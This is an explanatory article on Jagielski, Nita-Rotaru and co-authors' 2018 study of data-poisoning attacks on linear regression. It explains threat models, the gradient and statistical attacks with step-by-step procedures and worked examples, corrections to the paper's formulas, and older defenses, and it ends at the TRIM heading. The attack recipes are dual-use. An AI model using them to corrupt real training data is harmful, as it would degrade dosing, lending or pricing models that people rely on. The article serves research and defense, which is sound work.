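# Cristina Nita-Rotaru and co-authors on poisoning attacks against regression models

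## Linear regression, poisoned data and the attacker the authors assume

Linear regression predicts a number from other numbers. A hospital might use it to predict the drug dose a patient needs from age, weight and genes, and a lender might use it to predict the interest rate on a loan from the borrower's record. The method learns from past cases (the training data) for which the right answer is already recorded, so anyone who can add false cases to the training data can change the predictions. Security researchers call this data poisoning. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) worked out how to poison linear regression, how much harm this can cause and how a defender might respond.

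Each past case is a record with two parts: a list of features $x$, such as the patient's age and weight, and a response variable $y$, which is the number to predict. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

With $d$ features, the $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ make up the whole model, $d+1$ numbers in all. Jagielski and colleagues rescale every feature and response to between 0 and 1. They turn a category such as state of residence into yes-or-no columns, one per state.

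To fit the model, the learner looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the mean squared error (MSE) small. This is the average squared gap between prediction and truth over the $n$ training records:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

On the 0-to-1 scale, an MSE of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. Because MSE squares each error, a few large errors can outweigh many small ones. This helps an attacker, since a false record far from the line has a large effect on where the line is drawn.

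When a model has many weights, fitting the training data as closely as possible can make it fit accidents of the sample. The usual remedy is regularization, in which the learner minimizes the MSE plus a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$ on large weights, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The paper covers four variants of linear regression that differ only in this penalty. Ordinary least squares has none. Ridge regression uses half the sum of the squared weights, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$, which shrinks all of them toward zero. LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values, $\sum_j |w_j|$, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero, removing those features from the model. Elastic net mixes the ridge and LASSO penalties, in equal parts in this paper. These penalties discourage large weights, but they were not designed for malicious data, and the learner still treats every training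 record as genuine.

### An attack on the training data

Poisoning happens before or during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model already in use so that the model gets that input wrong. A privacy attack tries to extract information about the training data or the model without changing the predictions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use these classes for predictive models in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also separate data poisoning, where the attacker inserts or changes training records, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the model's parameters. The 2018 paper covers only data poisoning in which the attacker inserts records and cannot edit or delete the honest ones.

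The paper has six authors. Matthew Jagielski, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru worked at Northeastern University in Boston, Battista Biggio at the University of Cagliari and the company Pluribus One, and Chang Liu and Bo Li at the University of California, Berkeley. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2018. They do not state who contributed what.

Nita-Rotaru came to the subject from network security. Her faculty page, Northeastern University's *Cristina Nita-Rotaru*, describes her research as being at the intersection of security, distributed systems and computer networks, and lists "insider-resilient systems" among her interests. She had studied manipulated data before the 2018 paper. Her laboratory's project page, Northeastern University's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists a 2011 paper with Sheila Becker, Jeffrey Seibert and Radu State on "frog-boiling"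 attacks against systems that estimate the layout of a network. In these attacks, named after the fable of the frog that fails to notice slowly warming water, the attacker feeds in small lies over time so that no single one stands out. In 2014, she and Andrew Newell, Rahul Potharaju and Luojie Xiang published a study of integrity attacks against sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is favorable or hostile. The 2018 paper cites that study as one of the practical demonstrations of poisoning.

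Jagielski and colleagues (2018) call their work the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, and in places they also write that no one had considered poisoning in regression settings at all. The narrower claim is better supported. Liu, Li and Oprea had published a defense of linear regression against poisoning in 2017. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, also credit Mei and Zhu with an attack on a family of learning algorithms that includes linear regression. They appear to mean a 2015 paper that Jagielski and colleagues cite. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) nevertheless treats the 2018 paper as the only earlier work on regression. The 2018 paper added breadth (several attacks, two levels of attacker knowledge, four models and a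 new defense) and an attack that tunes the false response along with the false features.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

An availability attack makes predictions worse generally, until the model is useless to the people who rely on it. An integrity attack changes the predictions for chosen cases and leaves the rest unchanged. The authors write both as a bilevel optimization problem, in which the attacker looks for the false records that maximize the error of the model the learner then fits. For an integrity attack, the attacker would count only the error on the chosen cases. The authors test availability attacks and leave integrity attacks to future work.

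This restriction matters because an attacker out for money would often prefer a subtler attack, such as one that lowers the predicted rate for one class of borrower. Availability attacks are also easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues point out that they do so much damage that routine monitoring of a model's performance usually detects them, though the bad model may already be in use by then.

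The paper has two settings, which differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the fitted weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data or the weights. The attacker can, however, collect substitute data, fit a stand-in model to it and design the false records against that model.

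The paper's "black-box" attacker knows more than the term now implies. In the NIST taxonomy, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system beyond, perhaps, the ability to send it queries. An attacker who knows the feature representation and has data distributed like the training data is "gray-box". Vassilev and colleagues, including Oprea, therefore classify the regression attacks as white-box and gray-box. The paper's statistical attack, StatP, is closer to a true black-box attack because it needs only summary statistics and queries to the model.

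The attacker's reach has one cap and one range. The cap is $p$, the number of poisoning points that the attacker may add to the $n$ clean records. The range is [0,1]: within it, the attacker may give each feature and each response any value at all. The authors define the ratio $\alpha = p/n$ and, separately, the poisoning rate, which is the attacker's share of the final training set:

$$\frac{p}{n+p} = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

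If an attacker adds 100 false records to 400 clean ones, $\alpha$ is 100/400, or 25%, but the poisoning rate is 100/500, or 20%. The paper prints the rate as $n/N$, with $N = n+p$, which would give 80% here. This is a misprint for $p/N$, because the right-hand side of the equation is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also define the rate as $p/N$. Confusing $\alpha$ with the poisoning rate can make the error bound that Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors prove for their defense, TRIM, look smaller than it is. The bound contains the factor $1/(1-\alpha)$, and they give its maximum as 1.25 for $\alpha$ up to 20%. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the highest they test, $\alpha$ is 25% and the factor is 1.33.

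The effect of such a share is easiest to see in a model with no features, only the constant $b$. Least squares sets $b$ to the average response. If the 400 clean responses average 0.3 and the attacker adds 100 records with a response of 1, the average rises to (120 + 100)/500 = 0.44. Every prediction is too high by 0.14, and the MSE on the clean data rises by 0.14², or about 0.02. The shift equals the poisoning rate times the distance from the old average to the false value, 0.2 × 0.7. If the model has features, the attacker can also tilt the line and do much more damage.

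The experiments use poisoning rates from 4% to 20%, in steps of four points. The authors stop at 20% because earlier work rarely went higher, since attackers can usually control only a small fraction of the data, and because learning an accurate model may be infeasible beyond that point. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), a follow-up on linear regression, also takes 20% as the worst case a defender should plan for. Results at 20% are therefore best read as the edge of the plausible range, where the attacker is very well placed.

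### How much data can an outsider supply?

The authors argue that poisoning is realistic because many models need regular updates from fresh data, and each update gives attackers a new chance to poison the training data. For example, security companies train threat detectors on indicators from public platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can also post. In the personalized medicine that some people foresee, a model would adjust treatment using data crowdsourced from many patients, so someone who controlled a few devices could submit fake sensor readings.

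Later work by Vassilev and colleagues supports the point about retraining. They say poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, but they list documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release on Twitter in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family, which led to its misclassification. All of these systems learned continuously from what outsiders sent them. None of them was a regression model, though, and none of the cases includes a poisoning rate.

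The amount of data is the harder part, because "a few devices" will not make up a fifth of a large training set unless they report far more than the others. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on access. Between April and July 2023, it surveyed 271 people working with AI in industry. Of these, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public.

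An attacker could tamper with public data before it enters an otherwise inaccessible training set. Among the respondents whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but at least 42% used some, and 10% drew more than three quarters of their data from them. Grosse and colleagues compared the whole sample with 16 published poisoning studies, mostly on images. Thirteen of those studies altered 10–30% of the training data, and the other three altered more.

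| Share of training data from public sources | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Over 30% | under 30.3% (estimate) |
| No answer | 20.7% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that many poisoning papers study a setting that is rare in practice. This seems a little harsh. An attacker who needs to poison 20% of the training data can also target a model that takes half its data from public sources, so the last band counts too, and the two upper bands together make up as much as two fifths of the sample. But the attacker does not control those public sources, and would have to write two fifths of the public half to reach 20% overall. A newer survey by Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, does little to settle the matter, since it covered 12 professionals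 and its main result concerns who worries about such attacks.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, and that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for behavior the attacker chooses) in language models of very different sizes. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) casts doubt on whether attackers can get at such data, since developers clean what they collect from the web and can restrict access to it. Little of this carries over to the regression attacks, which target much smaller models. A backdoor is an integrity attack, and its success can depend on the number of false documents, whereas an availability attack on a linear model has to outweigh the honest records in a single average.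 In the constant-only example, a poisoned share of 0.01% would move the predictions by 0.00007.

The best argument for assuming a large share of poisoned data comes from industrial sensors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues complain that studies of regression poisoning often assume unrealistic attackers, yet they allow a larger share than the 2018 paper does. Factories and other sites tend to buy their devices from a few suppliers, so many devices have the same flaw, and an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest with almost no extra effort. If that is right, 20% may be modest for sensor data. It would still be a lot for hospital records or house sales, where an attacker has to forge each record separately.

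The authors also assume that the attacker can set every value in a poisoned record. If the only limit were that each feature must lie in [0,1], the attacker could invent a borrower who lives 40% in one state and 70% in another. The response variable is a bigger problem, because the person who supplies a record often does not supply its response. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction a label limit. In their example, which is close to one from Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors, an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process will label it. Similarly, a loan applicant can lie about income, but the lender sets the interest rate, which is the response variable in the paper's loan data.

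## How the gradient attack chooses its false records

An attacker who can set every value in a false record still has to pick good values, and which values are good depends on how the learner will refit the model around them. In symbols, the bilevel problem that Jagielski and colleagues pose is:

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, L(D_{tr}\cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

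Here $\theta = (w, b)$ is the model, $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data and $D_p$ is the set of $p$ false records. The learner's loss $L$ is the MSE plus any penalty on large weights. The attacker wants to maximize $W$, an error that it measures on clean records $D'$. The learner chooses the $\theta$ that minimizes $L$ on $D_{tr}$ and $D_p$ together, so the attacker can change $\theta$ only by changing $D_p$.

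Searching through every possible $D_p$ is hopeless. A hundred false records with 275 features each, the number in the paper's house-price data, come to 27,600 numbers once the responses are included. The attack therefore starts from a rough guess and improves it in small steps:

1. Copy $p$ records at random from the training data and give them wrong responses.
2. Fit the model on the clean and false records together.
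3. Take one false record $(x_c, y_c)$, work out which small change to it would raise $W$ fastest (the gradient), move it that way, and pull back any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Refit the model and go on to the next false record.
5. After a pass through all $p$ records, stop if $W$ has changed by less than 0.00001. Otherwise start another pass.

The researchers tried seven initial step sizes between 0.01 and 1 and kept the one that did the most damage at a poisoning rate of 20%. The attack cuts the step size by a quarter whenever a step makes no progress. They also tried many more sophisticated ways of choosing the starting features in step 1, but to their surprise, none did significantly better than picking records at random.

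### Ten houses

For example, suppose the clean data are ten houses with a single feature, $x$. Five have $x=0$ and a price of 0.3, and five have $x=1$ and a price of 0.7. The line $f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x$ fits them exactly, so the clean MSE is zero.

Now the attacker adds one false record at $(1, 0.3)$. The line still passes through 0.3 at $x=0$, but at $x=1$ it passes through the average of six prices, $(5 \times 0.7 + 0.3)/6 = 0.633$. Five of the ten houses now have an error of 0.067, and the clean MSE is 0.0022. Putting the false record at $(1, 0)$ instead lowers the line to 0.583 at $x=1$ and raises the clean MSE to 0.0068, about three times as much. Adding a second false record at $(1, 0)$ nearly triples the clean MSE again, to 0.02, because MSE squares the errors.

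A false record's effect depends on its features as well as its response. A false record at $(0.5, 0)$ raises the clean MSE to only 0.0021. It lies closer to the original line than $(1, 0)$ does, and because it is in the middle of the data, it lowers the line without tilting it.

### Deriving the gradient

Step 3 needs the rate at which $W$ changes as $x_c$ moves. Since $x_c$ affects $W$ only through the fitted model, the chain rule splits this rate into two factors:

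$$\nabla_{x_c} W = \left(\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_c}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta W$$

The second factor, the effect of the model on the attacker's objective, is easy to compute. If the objective $W$ is the MSE on $m$ clean records, this factor is $\frac{2}{m}\sum_j (f(x_j)-y_j)\,(x_j, 1)$. The first factor, the effect of the false record on the model, seems to require refitting the model after every small change to the record.

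The way around this uses a fact about minima. When the learner has finished fitting, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction: $\nabla_\theta L = 0$. (This is the simplest case of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions for an optimum.) If the attacker nudges $x_c$ and the learner refits, the slope must be zero again. So the direct effect of the nudge on the slope and the effect of the model's adjustment have to cancel:

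$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L + \nabla^2_\theta L\,\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_c} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\nabla^2_\theta L\right)^{-1}\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta L$$

For linear regression this becomes

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_c} \;\propto\; -\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda g & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1\end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top + (f(x_c)-y_c)\, I \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

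where $\mu$ is the average feature vector, $\Sigma$ is the average of $x x^\top$ over the training records and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $g$ comes from the penalty. It is zero for ordinary least squares and LASSO, $I$ for ridge and half of $I$ for the paper's elastic net. The authors put a factor of $2/n$ in front, whereas differentiating their loss gives $1/(n+p)$. This makes no difference to the attack, because a constant changes only the length of the gradient and the step size absorbs it. (Their loss also implies $\lambda/2$ where they have $\lambda$. The formula comes from an earlier paper that halves the squared error.)

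The derivation needs a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, because otherwise a zero slope doesn't guarantee that the learner has reached the best fit. A neural network's loss, for example, has many flat spots that are not its minimum. The derivation also needs the matrix to have an inverse. Without one, some change to the model would leave the fit equally good, so a false record's effect on the model would be undefined. Ridge regression always meets this condition because its penalty makes the loss strictly convex and the fit unique. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) also rely on this property in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*. Ordinary least squares and LASSO don't always meet the condition. If the data have one yes-or-no column per state, those columns add up to 1 in every honest record, which duplicates the constant term and leaves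 the matrix without an inverse. The 2018 paper does not discuss this case.

Computing time also limits the attack. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* that inverting the matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights. For the house-price model, which has 276 weights, that is about 21 million operations. A single inversion is fast, but the time adds up when the attack moves many false records many times. For a large neural network, the inversion is infeasible.

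### Three choices, and what BGD and OptP are

The procedure can vary in three ways. One is the wrong response that each copied record starts with, which can be $1-y$ or $1-y$ rounded to 0 or 1. For a house priced at 0.7, these rules give 0.3 and 0. The unrounded rule changes responses very little near the middle of the range, and it leaves 0.5 unchanged.

The attacker can also choose whether to move $x_c$ alone or $x_c$ and $y_c$ together. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept the response fixed because a category cannot change in small steps. In regression the response is a number, so the derivation can include it by adding one more column, $-(x_c, 1)$, to the right-hand matrix.

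Finally, the attacker can measure $W$ on the clean training data, with the learner's penalty included, or on a separate validation set, without the penalty. Using the training data requires no extra records, but because of the penalty, inflating the model's weights can raise $W$ even when it does not make predictions worse.

BGD, the baseline, starts at $1-y$, moves $x$ alone and measures $W$ on the training data. OptP is whichever combination did most damage to a given model on a given dataset:

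| Model | Data | Starting response | What moves | Error measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Drug doses | Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Training data |
| Ridge | Loans | Rounded | $x$ | Validation data |
| Ridge | House prices | Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Training data |
| LASSO | Drug doses | Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Training data |
| LASSO | Loans | Rounded | $x$ and $y$ | Validation data |
| LASSO | House prices | Unrounded | $x$ and $y$ | Validation data |

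Each OptP score is the best result from as many as eight combinations. Reporting the best result is reasonable for a worst-case study, because an attacker who knows the training data could run every combination and keep the strongest. An attacker with only substitute data could not be sure that the combination that worked best on that data would also work best on the real data. Reporting the best result also favors OptP in comparisons with BGD, which is a single combination.

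The baseline is also weaker than it had to be. Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors chose $1-y$ to imitate the label flips of attacks on classifiers, but they note that the two starting rules are identical when every response is 0 or 1, so rounding would have been an equally faithful adaptation. In the ten-house example, BGD copies a house at $(1, 0.7)$, changes its price to 0.3 and gets stuck, because $x$ is already at the edge of its range and $y$ cannot move. It ends with a clean MSE of 0.0022, while the rounded rule gives 0.0068 before any optimization.

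### From classifiers to regression

Most of this method predates the 2018 paper. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov used gradients to poison support vector machines, a type of classifier. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues extended the approach to LASSO, ridge and elastic net in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015). They used these regression methods to classify PDF files as malicious or harmless, and found that poisoning less than 5% of the training samples could make LASSO's choice of features almost random. BGD adapts their attack, and the gradient formula above is theirs. Biggio is also a co-author of the 2018 paper.

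Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, described the general method, which is to write the attack as a bilevel problem, replace the learner's problem with its KKT conditions and follow the gradient. They also attacked ordinary least squares, using records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The records show a warming trend, which the fictitious attacker wanted to hide by altering the numbers as little as possible. They found exact solutions for this case without the gradient procedure, and under one measure of effort the best attack changes the number for only one year.

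The lake example also weakens the 2018 paper's broader claim to be first, since Mei and Zhu had already tuned response values. But they edited existing responses to steer training toward a model they had chosen, whereas the 2018 attack adds new records and tunes their features and responses together.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, removed the need for a convex loss. They trace the learner's updates backwards and compute how each one depended on the false record, rather than assuming that training has reached a minimum. This works for neural networks, but linear regression does not need it, and the 2018 paper keeps the older method.

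### Where the false records end up

The authors also ask what a good false record looks like. For ordinary least squares, they prove that raising the error on the clean training data amounts to the same thing as driving the poisoned model's predictions away from the original model's. Writing $\theta_0 = (w_0, b_0)$ for the original model, they obtain a simple gradient for the response:

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial y_c} = \frac{2}{n}\left(f(x_c,\theta) - f(x_c,\theta_0)\right)$$

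If the false records have pulled the line down at $x_c$, this is negative, so the attacker gains by lowering $y_c$, which lowers the line further. The response keeps moving away from the original line until it reaches 0 or 1. In the ten-house example, a false record at $(1, 0.3)$ has lowered the prediction from 0.7 to 0.633, and the gradient pushes its price down to 0. The rounded starting rule does so well because it begins where the optimization tends to finish. With several false records, one that starts on the wrong side of the line can cross over to join the others, because the formula contains their combined effect. Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors used the same reasoning to develop StatP, which puts values at the edges without computing any gradient.

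Their formula for the features has a slip in it. As printed, it is

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial x_c} = \frac{2}{n}\left(f(x_c,\theta) - f(x_c,\theta_0)\right)(w_0 - 2w)^\top$$

but the preceding line of their own derivation, multiplied out, gives

$$\frac{2}{n}\Big[\left(f(x_c,\theta) - y_c\right)(w_0 - w) - \left(f(x_c,\theta) - f(x_c,\theta_0)\right)w\Big]^\top$$

To get from this to the printed version, one has to assume that $y_c = f(x_c,\theta_0)$, meaning that the false record lies exactly on the original line. A lone false record there would do nothing at all. (Like the formula for $y_c$, the longer version is itself an approximation that holds when clean data dominate, because it ignores the false records' own share of $\Sigma$ and $\mu$.)

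With one false record at $(1, 0)$ in the ten-house example, the true slope of $W$ in $x_c$ is 0.0169, while the longer formula gives 0.0202 and the printed one gives 0.0039. With two false records there, the weight $w$ has fallen from 0.4 to 0.2, so $w_0 - 2w$ is zero and the printed formula gives a slope of zero, although the true slope is 0.02. With three, the printed formula gives a slope with the wrong sign.

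The attack computes its steps from the matrix expression, not this formula, so the slip does not affect the experiments. Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors also describe $x_c$ as moving in two directions at once, away from the regression line and further in the direction the line has already been going. That description still holds, because the longer formula contains both movements. Its second term moves the record to where the fitted line is further from the record's response, and its first term moves it to where the poisoned and original lines are already further apart. For a record that lies beyond the poisoned line, as an effective one usually does, these terms reinforce each other, whereas in the printed formula they work against each other.

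### Stronger attacks and a learner that retunes

Following a gradient uphill finds a peak, but not necessarily the highest one. Suppose a false record starts at $x=0$ with its response fixed at 0.45, above the original line. At $x=1$ it would be below the line and do 2.8 times as much damage. But to get there it would have to cross the line, where it does no damage, so the gradient keeps it at $x=0$. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. The damage that OptP achieves is therefore a lower limit on what the same number of false records could do.

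Later work has found stronger attacks. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues observe that earlier attacks treat yes-or-no columns as ordinary numbers and then round them, which can make the attack much less effective when a category such as neighborhood strongly affects the price. Their method chooses exactly one category per false record as part of the optimization. Against ridge regression, it produced a higher MSE than the previous benchmark on both datasets tested, even though it kept the responses fixed. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) starts from the same bilevel problem for a related classifier and applies global optimization, which searches for the best solution overall instead of the nearest local one.

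In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Jialin Wen, Oprea and three colleagues kept the gradient procedure but changed the objective. They maximize

$$E = \left|\frac{L(D_{tr}\cup D_p)}{L(D_{tr})} - \frac{n+p}{n}\right|$$

where $L$ is now a sum over records instead of an average. If the false records resembled the clean ones, the loss would grow in proportion to the number of records and $E$ would be zero. They report larger errors than the 2018 attack at the same poisoning rate. But $E$ also counts the model's error on the false records themselves, which harms nobody. With one false record at $(1, 0)$ among the ten houses, that record accounts for five sixths of the total squared error. An attacker who wants bad predictions for real houses has better reason to use the 2018 objective.

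Other work suggests that such attacks look stronger than they are. The learner chooses the penalty strength $\lambda$, but most attack studies hold it constant as the poisoning rate rises. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) argued that this gives an "overly pessimistic" picture, and singled out the attack that BGD adapts. They let the learner retune $\lambda$ on a small set of trusted records, while the attacker, who also knew those records, optimized the attack against this retuning. The best $\lambda$ rose with the poisoning rate, and the error grew much less than with a $\lambda$ chosen on clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same in their 2023 study for LASSO-style penalties and neural networks, with poisoning rates up to 35%.

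It is unclear how much this weakens the 2018 results. Both retuning studies tested image classifiers, not linear regression. Jagielski and colleagues set $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which scores each candidate value on held-out slices of the training data, but they do not say whether they repeated this after poisoning. Repeating it might not have helped much, because the held-out slices would also contain false records, and the benefit in the retuning studies depends on having trusted data. Retuning also does not apply to ordinary least squares, which has no $\lambda$.

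Whether retuning helps also depends on how the attack changes the weights. A stronger penalty helps when poisoning has inflated them. In the ten-house example, poisoning flattens the line, and shrinking $w$ further increases the error. With two false records at $(1, 0)$, a penalty strong enough to force $w$ to zero raises the clean MSE from 0.02 to 0.047. Retuning on trusted houses would therefore leave $\lambda$ at zero and would not reduce the damage. Retuning may well help more in a model with hundreds of features, where the attacker has far more room to inflate weights, but testing this would require running the 2018 attacks against a learner that retunes.

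## The statistical attack, and whether false records can be told from honest ones

The gradient attack tends to push false records toward the edges of the allowed range, and it has to keep refitting the model to get them there. StatP, the other new attack in the 2018 paper, puts them at the edges directly. Jagielski and colleagues make each false record in four steps:

1. Estimate the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.
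2. Draw a random point from the multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with that mean and covariance.
3. Round each feature to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
4. Query the model for its prediction at that point, and set the response to 0 or 1, whichever is further from the prediction.

In the ten-house example, half the houses have $x=0$ and half have $x=1$, so a draw is equally likely to round to either. The model predicts 0.3 at $x=0$, so a false record there is placed at $(0, 1)$. It predicts 0.7 at $x=1$, so a false record there is placed at $(1, 0)$. Two such records raise the clean MSE to 0.0136 if they are at opposite ends and to 0.02 if they are at the same end. Two records placed deliberately at $(1, 0)$ also gave 0.02, so choosing the position at random does not weaken the attack much here.

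To use StatP, an attacker needs only the range of each value, the mean and covariance, and a way to query the model, and doesn't need the learning algorithm, the model's weights or any individual training record. The authors call this minimal information, but for 275 features the covariance matrix has 37,950 distinct entries. An outsider would need a sample of similar data to estimate them.

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger object in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that access to the trained model may also be unrealistic. This seems right for a hospital's internal dosing model and less so for a lender that quotes rates to anyone who applies. But the attacker may not need the query at all. If the estimated statistics include the response variable, the least-squares line follows from them:

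$$w = C_{xx}^{-1}\,c_{xy}, \qquad b = \bar{y} - w\cdot\bar{x}$$

Here $C_{xx}$ is the covariance matrix of the features, $c_{xy}$ contains each feature's covariance with the response, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the means. As before, $C_{xx}$ must have an inverse. The attacker only needs to know which half of the range the prediction falls in, so a rough line is usually enough.

### Do the false records look honest?

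Nita-Rotaru and her co-authors call their false records inliers, meaning points very similar to the honest data that still mislead the model. They say StatP's records come from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. This is true of the records drawn in step 2, but step 3 changes those records.

Suppose that floor area, on the 0-to-1 scale, has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about 2% of draws exceed 0.5, so rounding sets the other 98% to 0, the smallest floor area in the data, and the average for the false houses drops from 0.3 to 0.02. Rounding also distorts categories. If borrowers came evenly from 50 states, each state's yes-or-no column would average 0.02, and a draw would almost never round up to 1, so about 98% of the false borrowers would have no state.

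The claim holds in a weaker sense. A check that looks at one value at a time might find nothing wrong, because every value is inside the permitted range and a 0 or a 1 is ordinary in a yes-or-no column. But a false record can be detected from its combination of values and from its response, which is as far from the model's prediction as the range allows. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that defenses that reject extreme values can detect both StatP and the gradient attack.

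*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, by Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020), also gives direct evidence about the gradient attack. They used the distances from each record to its nearest neighbors to estimate how many dimensions the data seem to have at that spot, then took the ratio between this estimate and the same estimate for the neighbors. In house-price data with a poisoning rate of 20%, the ratio tended to be higher for false records than for honest ones, with some overlap. It separated them much less well in a dataset on the stability of an electrical grid, which has only 12 features.

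### Models that can bend

StatP's empty corners matter even more if the model is not linear. Müller and colleagues ran the attack on 26 datasets against a neural network and two other nonlinear models. With 10% of false records, the neural network's error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. (They label these figures MSE, but they are probably mean absolute errors, since most of their models have a clean MSE of about 0.003.)

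Their explanation is that honest records rarely have all their features at the extremes, so StatP's records don't conflict with the honest ones. A linear model has to fit both groups with one line, so false records in the corner change its predictions everywhere. A nonlinear model can fit those records and leave its predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. If this is right, nonlinear models would lose that protection wherever honest data sit in the corners, as in the ten-house example.

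Nonlinear models can still be poisoned. Müller and colleagues also tested the Flip attack, which keeps the features of real records from a substitute dataset and moves their responses to the far end of the range. It needs no queries, and at a poisoning rate of 4% it doubled the MSE of most models, both linear and nonlinear. *Closing the BIG-LID* (2021) also treats nonlinear models as vulnerable and proposes a defense for them.

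### Older defenses

The inlier claim matters because the 2018 paper uses it to explain why older defenses fail. Jagielski and colleagues tested three at length:

- Huber regression counts small errors squared, as usual, but lets large errors grow only in a straight line, so that outliers pull less on the fit.
- RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of the records, counts how many of the others it fits badly, and tries a new sample if there are too many.
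- RONI ("reject on negative impact"), which comes from spam filtering, trains with and without a given record and drops the record if including it makes predictions much worse.

The table covers ridge regression on house prices under OptP, the strongest gradient attack. The figures for Huber regression and RONI combine the attack's 60.22-fold increase with the further increase each defense caused, a factor of 3.28 for Huber regression and 18% for RONI.

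| Defense | MSE as a multiple of the clean model's |
|---|---|
| None | 60.22 |
| Huber regression | about 198 |
| RONI | about 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.66 |
| TRIM | within 1% of 1 |

The authors gave RANSAC two advantages. They tried five sizes for its initial sample and kept the one with the lowest MSE, and they accepted a model once it had fewer outliers than there were false records, a number a real defender would not know. They also tried a robust regression method by Chen and co-authors, but it raised the MSE by a factor of up to 63,087 over the undefended model, so they left it out of their graphs. They attribute this to its strong assumptions about the data, which their datasets do not meet.

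RONI's failures have a simpler explanation than false records that look honest. As the authors also point out, RONI can only catch records that do a lot of damage individually, and removing one of a hundred false records hardly changes the fit. RONI also judged each record on a sample of 50 that could itself contain false records.

For Huber regression and RANSAC, the number of features seems to matter more. Weerasinghe and colleagues ran the 2018 gradient attack on five datasets. On the three with 88 or more features, both methods did worse than no defense, and Huber regression as much as doubled the MSE on house prices. On a computer-hardware dataset with six features, RANSAC cut the MSE by 70–83% and Huber regression by 36–40%. If the attack made false records that resembled honest ones, both methods should have performed poorly there too. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that noise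 across many features hides the false records, but acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could imitate honest data.

Huber regression has another weakness, which counts against the inlier explanation. It limits the influence of extreme responses but not of extreme features, so a record with extreme values in many features can strongly affect the fitted line. Huber regression held up well against Flip, whose false records have extreme responses but real features. This comparison is only suggestive, because most of the datasets in the Flip tests have few features.

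### TRIM

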